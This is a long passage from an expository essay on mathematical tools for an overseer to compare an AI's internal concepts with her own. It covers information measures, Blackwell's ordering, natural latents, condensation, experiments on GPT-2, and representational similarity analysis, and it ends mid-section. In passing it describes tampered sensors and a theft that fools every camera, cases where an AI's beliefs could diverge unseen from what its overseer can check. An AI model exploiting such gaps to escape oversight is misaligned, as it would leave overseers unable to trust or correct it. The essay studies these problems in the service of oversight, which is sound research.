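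If the two networks give exactly the same probability to every answer for every input, the conclusion reverses. Their input vectors must then be the same up to a linear transformation, provided the vectors use all the available dimensions. The tiny probabilities of wrong answers contain the missing information, but KL divergence gives them almost no weight. Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose a distance based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and prove that networks close to each other by this measure have similar representations. An overseer who can obtain an AI's full probabilities therefore has reason to examine the small ones too. Even a perfect match would cover only the vectors that directly produce the predictions, and these may omit much of what the network has computed.

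### Comparing variables through a joint distribution

Now suppose a researcher can record the value of the human's variable and the value of the AI's variable in the same situations, many times over. The record gives her a joint distribution, from which she can calculate the conditional entropy of each variable given the other. If X and Y are the two variables,

H(X | Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x | y).

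When all states are equally likely, p(x | y) is the share of cell y that lies inside cell x. In the example with eight states, the AI's cells 1–3 and 7–8 each lie entirely inside one of the human's cells, so they leave no uncertainty about the human's variable. Cell 4–6 has one state in one of the human's cells and two in the other, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty, and the world is in that cell with probability 3/8. The average uncertainty about the human's variable once the AI's is known is therefore 0.34 bits.

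In the other direction, the human's cell 1–4 has three states in one of the AI's cells and one in another (0.81 bits of uncertainty), and the cell 5–8 has two states in each of two AI cells (1 bit). On average, knowing the human's variable leaves 0.91 bits of uncertainty about the AI's.

| Quantity in the eight-state example | Bits |
|---|---|
| Human's variable given the AI's, H(X \| Y) | 0.34 |
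| AI's variable given the human's, H(Y \| X) | 0.91 |
| Mutual information, H(X) − H(X \| Y) | 0.66 |
| Variation of information, H(X \| Y) + H(Y \| X) | 1.25 |

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is the same in both directions. Variation of information is the sum of the uncertainty that remains about each variable once the other is known. *Comparing clusterings* (Meila, 2007) describes it as the information lost and gained in switching from one way of sorting the data to another. Variation of information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of items, which is 3 bits for eight states (*MCbiF*, 2025).

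The two conditional entropies matter more to an overseer than their sum. The 0.34 bits are the uncertainty she would still have about her own question if the AI told her the value of its variable. The 0.91 bits are the uncertainty she would still have about the AI's variable if she knew the value of her own. If the AI's variable were strictly finer than hers, the first number would be zero, because the AI's variable would determine hers, but the second could still be very large. A researcher who reported only the first number would show how well the AI can answer the overseer's question, but not how much the AI can distinguish that she hasn't asked about.

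Variation of information has the advantage over the separate entropies of being a true metric, as Meila shows. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two variables is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If an overseer's variable is 0.3 bits from a variable used by a small, well-studied AI, and that variable is 0.5 bits from one inside a larger AI, then the overseer's variable is at most 0.8 bits from the larger AI's, provided that all three distances come from the same joint distribution.

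None of these figures measures a difference in belief. Suppose the overseer and the AI both have the variable "valve open or shut" and sort every situation in the same way. The variation of information is then zero, even if she gives "open" a probability of 0.01 and the AI gives it 0.99, although the KL divergence between their beliefs is 6.5 bits. The measure also does not depend on labels, so it would be zero if the AI's variable had the value 1 whenever hers had the value 0. Crutchfield (1990), in *Information and Its Metric*, built the same property into an earlier distance between information sources by treating all recodings of a source as the same source. This is reasonable for comparing what two variables distinguish, but the overseer still has to find out which of the AI's values means "open".

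The variation of information also depends on whose probabilities we use. The figures in the table assume that all eight states are equally likely. If we instead use the AI's later beliefs of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for its three cells, and spread each evenly over the states inside it, the variation of information rises from 1.25 to 1.46 bits. It rises, even though the variables are the same, because the AI has become more confident that the world is in the cell where the two variables match worst.

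A joint distribution over the human's variable x and the AI's variable y contains a translation map, since p(x | y) gives the probability of each human value for each AI value. Anyone who has the joint distribution could therefore translate the AI's belief directly, and a distance computed from it has the same problems as a translation. Two variables that agreed throughout the recording will be zero bits apart, even if tampering would make them differ. Choosing the closest of many candidates also biases the distance downwards.

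Entropy is also an average, so a rare event may add little to it, however serious the event is. Suppose the AI can tell which days will end in an explosion at the chemical plant, about one in a thousand, and the overseer has no variable for this. She lacks 0.011 bits of information a day. If the AI also knows whether a coin in the manager's pocket is showing heads, she lacks a full bit about the coin, nearly ninety times as much, though any overseer would care more about the explosions.

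### Comparing variables by the decisions they support

The explosion matters because someone could evacuate the plant. The statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information leads to better choices than another, and he called these sources experiments. In an experiment, each state determines the probability of each signal one might receive. A variable is an experiment with no noise, because each state always gives the same signal, which is the cell it belongs to.

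Experiment B is a *garbling* of experiment A if one can imitate B using only A's signal and perhaps some dice. One takes whatever signal A gave and replaces it with another, at random if necessary, without looking at the state again. If the imitation has the same signal probabilities as B in every state, B is a garbling of A. Blackwell's theorem is that the following two conditions are equivalent:

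1. Whatever the decision maker's prior probabilities, available actions and payoffs, she can expect to do at least as well with A as with B.
2. B is a garbling of A.

The second condition implies the first, because someone who has A can garble its signal and then do what she would have done with B (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017, *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*). The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it for two states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein extended it to all experiments with finitely many outcomes, according to *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953), which removes that restriction. A modern proof considers the set of all behaviour patterns that A makes possible, where a pattern gives the probability of each action in each state. If B is not a garbling of A, B allows some pattern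 outside this set, and one can construct payoffs that reward that pattern more than any pattern A allows.

For variables without noise, garbling just means merging cells. One variable supports every choice that another does exactly when it is at least as fine. In the eight-state example, neither variable is finer than the other, so there must be some decision for which each is the better one to have. Two bets are enough to show this:

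| Bet | Chance of winning with the human's variable | Chance of winning with the AI's variable |
|---|---|---|
| Is the state in 1–4? | 1 | 7/8 |
| Is the state in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–8? | 5/8 | 1 |

In many pairs of variables, neither will dominate the other. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, considers what happens if someone can choose a source after learning what the decision is. In his example, there are three equally likely states. The first source reveals whether the state is number 1, and the second reveals whether it is number 3. If the question is "Is it number 1?", the first source always gives the right answer and the second allows a correct guess two times in three. For "Is it number 3?", their scores are reversed. A third source, which picks one of the two at random and reports which it picked, scores 5/6 on both questions. Neither of the original sources dominates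 the third, but someone who can choose between them after hearing the question does better on both questions than someone using the third. An overseer might similarly rely on her own instruments for some decisions and on the AI's variable for others, so the AI's variable doesn't need to be better for every decision.

More bits of information do not guarantee better decisions. A numerical example from Rauh and colleagues can be pictured as a machine that has no fault (probability 3/8), a faulty valve (3/8) or a faulty pump (1/4). An engineer can replace only one part, and succeeds if it is the faulty one. One gauge gives her 0.66 bits of information about the machine, and with it she succeeds in 3/8 of all cases. Another gives her only 0.31 bits, but with it she succeeds in 1/2. The first gauge is good at showing when nothing is wrong, but this does not help her succeed because there is then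 no faulty part to replace.

Blackwell's ordering gives no verdict on how much worse one variable is than another. Lucien Le Cam, another statistician, introduced a measure called *deficiency* to fill this gap, and in Le Cam (1974), in *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations*, he used it to study how much a larger sample adds to a smaller one. One imitates B from A as well as possible, and takes the error in whichever state the imitation is worst:

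δ(A, B) = min over garblings K of the largest TV(K(A), B) in any state.

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Wang gives a proof that the deficiency δ(A, B) is also the most anyone could lose by having A instead of B in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. If A can imitate B perfectly, δ(A, B) is zero and Blackwell's theorem applies.

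In the eight-state example, the deficiency is 1/2 in both directions. The worst case for the AI's variable is a decision maker who knows that the state is 4 or 5, thinks the two equally likely, and has to say which it is. She can tell which from the human's variable but can only guess from the AI's. The worst case for the human's variable is the same problem with states 3 and 4. The difference between 0.34 and 0.91 bits disappears because deficiency allows any prior probabilities, including ones that put all the weight on two states on either side of a cell boundary.

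*Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) defines a weighted deficiency, which instead fixes the probabilities in advance. If all eight states are equally likely, someone who has the AI's variable instead of the human's can lose at most 1/8, and someone who has the human's variable instead of the AI's can lose at most 3/8. The losses in the two bets equal these maximums.

Both versions have drawbacks for an overseer. The weighted version again understates the importance of a rare explosion. The unweighted version is 1/2 for the explosion, but it is also 1/2 for the coin in the manager's pocket, because someone could always construct a bet on the coin. For variables without noise, the unweighted version is never between 0 and 1/2, so an overseer can't use it to identify differences small enough to neglect.

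This can be fixed by measuring how much each variable would improve the decisions that the overseer actually faces. Suppose an evacuation costs £1,000 and prevents all harm, while an explosion with people on site costs £10 million. Without the AI's variable, she should evacuate every day, which costs £1,000 a day. With it, she evacuates one day in a thousand, at an average cost of £1 a day. The explosion variable is therefore worth £999 a day to her, while the coin variable is worth nothing. This is the first of these measures to rank the two correctly, but it requires her to know that explosions are possible and what they cost. Like the entropies, it measures what the AI could tell her, not what it currently believes. It also requires a list of states on which both variables are defined, which the overseer doesn't usually have.

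### Comparing distributions without labels

Cai and Lim's distance requires no shared states, observables or decisions. It compares a distribution μ with a higher-dimensional distribution ν, either by projecting ν into the space of μ (the projection distance) or by extending μ into the space of ν (the embedding distance), and takes the smallest divergence that results. The allowed maps from the larger space to the smaller have the form x ↦ Vx + b, where V rotates the space and drops some dimensions, and b shifts the result.

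The two distances are equal. Projecting two distributions never increases the divergence between them, so the projection distance can't be the larger one. To show that it can't be the smaller one either, let β be the best projection of ν, and let α be distributed like μ in the directions that were kept and like ν in the directions that were dropped. Then α differs from ν only in the way that μ differs from β, so the two divergences are the same.

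Shifts and rotations don't add to Cai and Lim's distance, so it was zero for the two opposite reactor forecasts. The ordinary KL divergence in such a case can be very large. Suppose one forecaster describes tonight's temperature with a bell curve centred on −3 degrees and expects the pipes to freeze, while another centres hers on +3 and does not. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1 degree, their KL divergence is about 26 bits, but Cai and Lim's distance is zero.

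For normal distributions, the measure depends only on the standard deviations, not the means. If two forecasters both expect +3 degrees, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 2, the distance from the first to the second is 0.46 bits, although neither would run the taps to keep the pipes from freezing. Two forecasters with the same standard deviation are at distance zero, even if their means are so far apart that they disagree about whether the pipes will burst.

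The problem gets worse as the AI's belief gets more complicated, because a rich enough belief would be at a distance of zero from nearly everyone's. Suppose the human's belief is a bell curve along one dimension, and the AI's is a bell-shaped distribution over many dimensions, narrow in some directions and wide in others. If the width of the human's curve is between the AI distribution's narrowest and widest widths, the AI's distribution has exactly that width in some direction, and the distance is zero.

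Fixing V and b in advance so that degrees stay degrees could prevent this, but V and b would then be a translation map. Leaving them free is an extreme form of charity. Cai and Lim mention the Gromov–Wasserstein distance as an alternative for distributions of different dimensions. It compares the distances between points in one space with the distances between points in the other, so it also stays the same when either distribution is shifted or rotated.

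### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it requires | Question it answers | What can differ when it is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive divergence | Shared observables | Do the agents expect to see the same things? | Beliefs about anything that doesn't affect the predictions compared |
| Conditional entropy and variation of information | A joint distribution over both variables | How much does one agent's variable reveal about the other's? | Beliefs about the variable, and anything that never varied in the record |
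| Blackwell's ordering and deficiency | A shared list of states | Could someone choose as well with one variable as with the other? | Beliefs about the variable |
| Cai and Lim's distance | Only the two distributions | Do the distributions have the same shape? | What the distributions are about, and which outcomes each agent expects |

Predictive divergence is the only one of these measures that compares what the agents believe about the same things without a translation map or a joint list of states. The measures based on decisions are better for finding which things are worth asking about. An overseer could use them together. If a distinction would change what she does, she can look for an observation that depends on it and compare the AI's prediction with her own, as with Alice's strain of bacteria. She can't do this for a distinction that neither she nor anyone advising her has thought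 of, so she would need some reason to believe that the AI's variables correspond to hers.

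## Conditions under which translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, found conditions that would give her such a reason. They ask when one agent can be sure that her latent variable is a function of another agent's, so that anyone who knew the other agent's variable could work out hers. She doesn't get to look inside the other agent's model. She may assume only three things about the two of them:

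1. They divide what they observe into the same two observables, X₁ and X₂.
2. They give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
3. Each agent's latent variable explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂.

The agents can still disagree about anything outside X₁ and X₂. Their latent variables can differ as much as Quine feared, provided those variables meet the third assumption.

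### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable Λ (lambda) *mediates* between two observables if they are independent once Λ is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ).

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. If the molecules in the left half are fast, those in the right half are more likely to be fast too, because both are signs of a hot gas. But if you already know the temperature, you learn almost nothing about the molecules on the right from the exact motion of those on the left.

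A latent variable is *redundant* if it can be determined from either observable alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). In practice, it is enough for the conditional entropies H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) to be small. Temperature also meets this condition, since measuring either half gives a precise estimate of it. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across patches of a photograph of its frame, because every patch shows it. The colour may not mediate between the patches, however, since they also share the same light.

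A natural latent is a latent variable that mediates between observables, meaning they are independent given it, and is redundant, meaning it can be inferred from any one of them. For two observables X₁ and X₂, an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity computed from X₁ always equals a quantity computed from X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity. The toy text in *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) meets this standard. A coin toss picks the topic, animals or tools, and each word is then independently "cat" or "dog" for animals, or "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Any one word reveals the topic, and the words are independent given the topic.

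Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the observables determines any variable that is redundant across them. Suppose the overseer's variable is the temperature and the AI's is something unfamiliar that mediates between the two halves of the gas. The argument is short:

1. Fix a value of the AI's variable. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
2. The temperature computed from X₁ and the temperature computed from X₂ are therefore independent too.
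3. But these two temperatures are always equal.
4. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies. Each value of the AI's variable therefore goes with exactly one temperature.

The AI might keep a list of a thousand numbers, none of which its designers would call a temperature, and the temperature would still be a function of that list.

The theorem tolerates small errors. If the AI's variable leaves ε₁ bits of mutual information between the observables, and either observable alone leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the overseer's variable, then the AI's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about hers. (*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* has a more compact proof of the theorem than the original.)

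Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, since the flips are independent once it is known. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because someone who saw only the second batch could usually guess it. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty would remain, nearly all of it from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of a half. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, or 0.058 if one tracks the two redundancy errors separately. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

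### Why the guarantee needs redundancy

The converse also holds. If the overseer's variable mediates, and she wants it to be a function of *whatever* mediating variable the AI might use, then it has to be redundant. The AI could, after all, use X₁ itself as its latent variable. X₁ mediates trivially, because once its value is fixed it has no variation left to share with X₂. The overseer's variable must then be a function of X₁, and by the same argument it must be a function of X₂. (As a reader pointed out, she has to assume that her own variable mediates. A variable with only one value is a function of everything and would otherwise pass.)

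For example, suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and two sensors each independently give the wrong reading 10 per cent of the time. The overseer's latent variable is the position of the valve. It mediates between the readings, but one reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, so it is far from redundant. The AI's latent variable is instead the first reading, which it expects the second to match 82 per cent of the time. The two agents make identical predictions about the sensors. When both readings are "open", the overseer is 98.8 per cent sure that the valve is open, but the AI has no variable for the valve.

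More sensors would help. With two groups of five, one group leaves only 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the valve's position, so any AI that met the assumptions would have a variable that determined that position to within 0.09 bits. But the sensors' errors have to be independent. If an intruder can feed one false signal to all ten sensors, both groups will show that signal whatever the valve's position. The natural latent is then "what the sensors show", and the theorem guarantees a translation of that instead of the valve's position.

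The converse rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible AI, including one that uses raw readings as its concepts. An overseer who knows more about her AI than the three assumptions specify could still have good grounds for translating variables that aren't natural latents.

### What shared predictions already settle

The theorem is about variables, but its exact assumptions also imply that the two agents have the same beliefs about any natural latent. For example, the temperature is a function of X₁, and both agents give the same probability to every value of X₁, so they give the same probability to every temperature. An overseer who had checked all the assumptions would already know that she and the AI agreed about the temperature.

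The guarantee becomes useful when the AI has observed something the overseer has not. A reader of the online version of *Natural Latents* suggests that a human and an AI could start with the same predictions, and the AI could then make the observations. The human could in principle work out the temperature from the AI's latent variable without seeing the readings. The same reader adds that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

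The theorem doesn't apply to the diamond in the vault. The camera doesn't determine whether the diamond is there, so the diamond isn't redundant and therefore isn't a natural latent. To make it redundant, the overseer would need to add another observable, such as what a guard would find. But she and the AI disagree about what a guard would find, which violates the theorem's assumption that the two agents share their predictions.

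### When the predictions differ

Real agents never make exactly the same predictions, and the theorem is much less tolerant of this than of errors in mediation or redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell gave a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. The problem arises when agents give a small probability to a world with a quite different structure. Suppose one tape holds 1,000 random bits, and a second tape holds either a copy of them or unrelated noise. The overseer gives the copy a probability of 0.999, and the AI gives the noise a probability of 0.999. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 10 bits, but their latent variables differ by about 1,000 bits, because the overseer's contains all the bits the tapes share and the AI's can be empty.

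They recovered a weaker guarantee for latent variables constructed by resampling the observables. Its error bound, which they call mediocre, grows with the number of variables. In the discussion of the 2025 theorem, they also mention a version based on algorithmic information theory that does hold under approximate agreement, but they expect an AI that updates on new observations to run into the original problem.

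Scientific discoveries are meant to change predictions, but the theorem can still apply to observables for which predictions stay nearly the same. Suppose a chemist in 1750 sorts clear liquids into water and alcohol. He can tell which he has by boiling one half of a sample or by freezing the other half, so "water" is close to a natural latent over the two results. A modern chemist, who knows that water is H₂O, makes nearly the same predictions about boiling and freezing. Her latent variables must therefore determine whether the liquid is what he called water, so his concept can still be expressed in her model. The theorem does not apply if the observables also include what happens when an electric current passes through the liquid, because the chemists' predictions then differ. She expects two volumes of hydrogen for each volume of oxygen, while he does not know of either gas.

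Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists could use natural latents to choose concepts that will survive future theories. This should work for concepts tied to predictions that the future theory keeps. The chemist in 1750 could be fairly confident that later theories would keep predictions about boiling points, but an overseer has less reason to be confident about which of her own predictions a more capable AI would keep.

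### Latent variables with noise in them

A model's latent variable may contain irrelevant noise, as when it combines the topic of Kirchner's toy text with the result of a private coin toss. No word reveals the toss, so the combined variable isn't redundant, although it contains everything the words have in common. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a *stochastic* natural latent. It must still mediate, but the weaker redundancy condition requires only that, once one observable is known, the other gives no further information about the latent variable.

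They wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a noise-free one exists too, with errors at most a fixed multiple of the original ones. In 2025 they announced a proof with a multiple of 9. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal error in it, and Lorell (2025) repaired only part of the argument, using a different measure of divergence. In *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, Lorell (2026) proved the result for two observables with a multiple of 1,771, with the help of language models and the proof checker Lean. Other contributors soon reduced the multiple to 96 and proved a version for any number of observables.

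With a multiple of 96, if the noisy variable's errors total 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees a clean variable with errors of at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly enough to leave a yes-or-no variable undetermined. Numerical searches suggest that the true multiple is about 2. If someone proves that, an overseer could start from the noisy variables that real models contain and lose little by cleaning them up. A stricter version of the theorem, which would not allow the mediation error to rise at all, is false, so there is a limit to how clean the result can be.

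### Condensation

Natural latents suit a world with one hidden variable behind all the observables, but most subjects have variables at several levels. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers this case.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little as possible. For example, a notebook on differential equations should be tagged with both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Otherwise the notebooks on those two subjects would each have to explain the equations, and the clerk would carry the explanation twice for a visitor who asked about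 both.

In the mathematical version, the questions are the values of the observables and the notebooks are latent variables. Each latent variable has a scope, which is the set of observables it serves. For any set A of observables, the *conditioned score* is

score(A) = Σ H(Yᵢ | all latent variables with a larger scope that contains the scope of Yᵢ),

where the sum runs over every latent variable Yᵢ whose scope overlaps A. The entropies are conditional because the clerk who fetches a notebook also fetches every notebook whose tags include all of its tags, so it need not repeat what they contain. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the observables in A, because the clerk has to carry at least enough to answer the questions.

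Kirchner's toy text illustrates what the score rewards. A three-word text contains 4 bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice of each word within that topic.

| How the information is filed | Bits to answer for one word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word on its own | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
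| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Filing the topic under all three words gives a *perfect condensation*, one whose score equals the joint entropy for every set of observables. *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) lists the requirements. The latent variables that serve an observable must together determine it, and that observable alone must determine each of them. The latent variables must also form a hierarchy in which those with larger scopes account for all the dependence among those with smaller ones.

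Eisenstat's agreement theorem applies to any two perfect condensations of the same observables. For any given scope, the latent variables in one agent's model whose scopes equal or contain it are, taken together, a function of those in the other agent's model, and vice versa. Individual latent variables need not match, because the agents may distribute the same information differently between levels.

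When the scores are only close to perfect, some information may leak into variables with neighbouring scopes. The general theorem therefore uses a somewhat larger collection of variables from the second model to recover a variable in the first. It bounds the remaining uncertainty by how far the variables depart from the hierarchy, plus how much the observables leave undetermined.

### A hierarchy of clusters

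Gillen and Chiang illustrate the theory with 36 points on a plane. The points always form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups whose members lie fairly close together. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of two diagonals. The researchers compare three models that could all generate the same data.

One model generates the points in order, each based on all the earlier ones. It scores perfectly on questions about the first point but terribly on questions about the last, because locating the last point requires going through the other 35. Another model feeds a single list of random numbers through a neural network to produce all the points at once. It scores well only on questions about every point. The third model has a variable for the shape, one for the centre of each group and one for the centre of each cluster, plus separate noise for each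 point. It scores well on most questions, and its variables are probably the ones a person looking at the picture would name.

Even this model isn't a perfect condensation, because one point only roughly indicates its cluster's centre. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits any excess in the score into two parts: uncertainty that remains about the latent variables once the relevant observables are known, and dependence between the latent variables that the hierarchy doesn't explain. The excess in the cluster model is mainly of the first kind, while the excess from filing the toy text's topic under too few words is of the second. A researcher can therefore tell whether to collect more data or reorganise the variables.

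The 36 points have no natural latent. A variable that mediated between all of them would have to contain the centres of all four clusters, and no single point reveals more than one centre. They have something close to a *weak* natural latent, which one can recover from the observables after leaving out any one of them. Gillen and Chiang prove that a condensation always yields weak natural latents, and that it yields an ordinary natural latent for any subset of observables with no further structure, such as the points in a single cluster. Conversely, one can turn any natural latent into a condensation with at most double the error. The agreement theorem for natural latents is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's.

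### Whether such variables exist in real data

Some data have no good condensation. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and a third observable records whether they match. Any two of the three observables are independent, yet together they determine the third. Storing all three separately means reading 3 bits to answer a question about all of them, when 2 would be enough. Storing only the coins means reading 2 bits to learn whether they match, though the answer contains only 1. No arrangement is best for every question. Demski notes that perfect condensation can be impossible even approximately for this kind of reason.

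A related problem arises in factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain scores on many tests by a few hidden abilities. According to *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026), the values of the hidden factors remain partly undetermined even when the number of factors and their rotation are fixed. Peeters treats the factor model as a minimal version of today's generative networks. Like the valve with unreliable sensors, a hidden ability can explain the correlations between the scores even though the scores don't fully determine its value.

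Eisenstat accepts that the conditions for perfect condensation are too strict for most data. His *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes a relaxed version, almost perfect condensation, in which recovering a latent variable may require a large group of observables. In his example, each observation is the sum of two rolls from a collection of biased dice, and many observations share each die, so a die's bias can be recovered from many sums together but not from one. If the scopes of the latent variables are also different enough, two such condensations should match one to one. He admits that the example is artificial and asks for better ones.

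Ordinary scenes can break even the relaxed conditions. Suppose a model of a picture has one variable for the position of a tree and another for the shape of a branch. If the branch is tiny compared with the tree, the model can locate the tree without using the branch. If the branch is large, the two variables become entangled, and their scopes are no longer well separated, as the conditions require. Physical systems with structure at every scale have the same difficulty. Eisenstat's simplest case is a random walk. One agent might summarise it by the positions after steps 50, 25 and 75, and another by those after steps 40, 20 and 70. Their variables don't correspond one to one, but a few of one agent's variables should nearly determine each of the other's. That would often be good enough for an overseer, who needs to recover the AI's variable, whether that takes one of her own or three.

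Both theories also require the agents to divide the observations in the same way. Demski points out that any division already imposes a conceptual frame. A human might divide a video into objects and an AI might divide it into patches of pixels, and a variable that is redundant across the objects needn't be redundant across the patches. The ontology mismatch that the theorems were supposed to rule out can therefore return in the choice of X₁ and X₂. Demski also finds the information desk artificial as a model of thought, since it accounts for the effort of fetching information but not of computing with it.

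### A test on small language models

Kirchner appears to have been the first to calculate the conditioned score for real networks, including GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. He ran 50,000 short texts at a time through a network and extracted candidate concepts from its internal activity. One method was a sparse autoencoder, which describes the activity with a few directions chosen from a large set. Another was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. He used random directions as a control. He turned each direction into a yes-or-no concept whose scope was the set of word positions it correlated with.

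| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Eight artificial tokens with seven planted concepts | The sparse autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the possible saving, well ahead of the other methods |
| Openings of children's stories | The sparse autoencoder led by a smaller margin, and its best concept was "once upon a time there was a" |
| Word lists in which the first word is repeated | Principal component analysis won clearly |
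| Random passages from the web | No method saved more than about 0.1 bits |

The word lists shared one concept, the identity of the first word, which had 50 possible values. The sparse autoencoder produced concepts such as "the first word is *gym*", each true of about one list in 50. Principal component analysis produced vague concepts, each true of about one list in five. Four of these vague concepts give more information about which of the 50 words came first than four of the autoencoder's concepts do, so concepts that no human would use can score higher.

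The failure on web text may come from the choice of observables. Kirchner divided the text by word position, and the seventh word of a random passage has no regular connection with the second. Dividing the text into phrases or clauses might work better, but someone would have to choose that division.

These experiments show that the score can rank methods sensibly on data with known structure. They aren't evidence that different agents arrive at the same concepts, because Kirchner didn't compare the concepts found in two good condensations. He suggests doing so by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their concepts and scopes match. Researchers have measured convergence between networks in other ways. Wentworth and Lorell cite some of that work as a reason to expect shared concepts, but it doesn't test either theorem's conditions.

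### Finding the translation inside a network

Even if the conditions hold and the overseer knows that the temperature is a function of the AI's latent variable, she still doesn't know which function it is or which part of the network contains the latent variable. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* shows how to construct a natural latent from the probabilities of the observables, but this gives her a variable of her own, not the location of the AI's variable in the network. Eisenstat's paper likewise defines a good condensation without giving an algorithm for finding one. When a reader asked about applications to AI safety, the reply under *Natural Latents* was that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused".

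The function may also be hard to compute. If the AI's latent variable were an encrypted copy of X₁, it would mediate just as well as X₁ does, and the temperature would be a function of it, but the overseer couldn't use this fact without the key. Both theories allow this because they measure information in bits, and an encrypted message contains as many bits as the original. She also can't expect to find the function by searching through ever more complicated ones, because of the problem with overly flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues found.

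*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) comes closer to showing where a model's beliefs are located. It assumes that hidden concepts generate the text and that a language model has learned to predict the next word. If the possible next words are varied enough and the context nearly determines the concepts, then the model's internal representation is approximately a linear mixture of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context. This relationship is much simpler than encryption, and it involves the model's degrees of belief, which are what an overseer wants. But she would still have to separate the mixture into its parts and identify the part about the valve. The condition on the context also excludes cases where the text leaves a concept seriously in doubt.

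A theorem of this kind gives the overseer a reason to look for a variable, and perhaps to try simple functions first. To recognise the variable, she needs some cases in which she already knows its value. She can easily get such cases for the temperature of a gas, but she may have none for a theft that fools every camera.

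## Comparing the geometry of representations

These theorems don't settle whether real networks and people use corresponding variables. Most experiments on that question compare which things two agents treat as similar, rather than their variables. An AI at a chemical plant may represent a fire with a thousand numbers that its overseer can't interpret, but she can still check whether they are close to the numbers it uses for a gas leak.

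### Representational similarity analysis

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis in 2008. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early use, in which they compared the responses of people and monkeys to pictures of animate and inanimate objects. They had brain scans from the people and recordings of single cells from the monkeys, and nobody can say which cell corresponds to which point in a scan. They could still work out, for each species, which pictures produced similar activity. The method has three steps:

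1. Present the same items to both agents.
2. For each agent, fill in a dissimilarity matrix, which is a table of how different the agent treats each pair of items as being. For a network, this can be the distance between its internal activity for the two items. For a person, it can be a rating.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two matrices. It is 1 if both agents put the pairs in the same order, from most to least similar, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

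Nili, Wingfield and colleagues explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014) that the matrix shows which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

Suppose the overseer compares how she and the AI represent four events: a fire, a fire drill, a gas leak, and a sensor that wrongly reports gas. She groups them by whether anyone is in danger, while the AI groups them by what the instruments record. The AI therefore treats a drill much like a fire, since both set off the fire alarm.

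| Pair | Overseer's dissimilarity (rank) | AI's dissimilarity (rank) | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire and drill | 8 (5) | 1 (1) | 4 |
| Fire and gas leak | 2 (1) | 7 (4) | 3 |
| Fire and sensor fault | 9 (6) | 8 (5) | 1 |
| Drill and gas leak | 7 (4) | 9 (6) | 2 |
| Drill and sensor fault | 3 (2) | 6 (3) | 1 |
| Gas leak and sensor fault | 6 (3) | 2 (2) | 1 |

With m pairs and no ties, the rank correlation is

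ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1)),

where d is the difference in rank. The squared differences add up to 32, so ρ is 1 − 192/210, or 0.09. The overseer would correctly conclude that the AI organises these events quite differently from her.

Only the order matters, so the two agents can use different scales. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* compares this to asking whether Madison, Wisconsin, has the same layout as São Paulo, which is a sensible question even though São Paulo is far larger.

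The result depends heavily on which items the overseer chooses. If she had chosen a fire, a gas leak, a delivery and a lunch break, both agents would probably have grouped the two emergencies together and the two routine events together. The correlation would have been high, and she would not have learned that the AI confuses drills with fires.

### Centred kernel alignment

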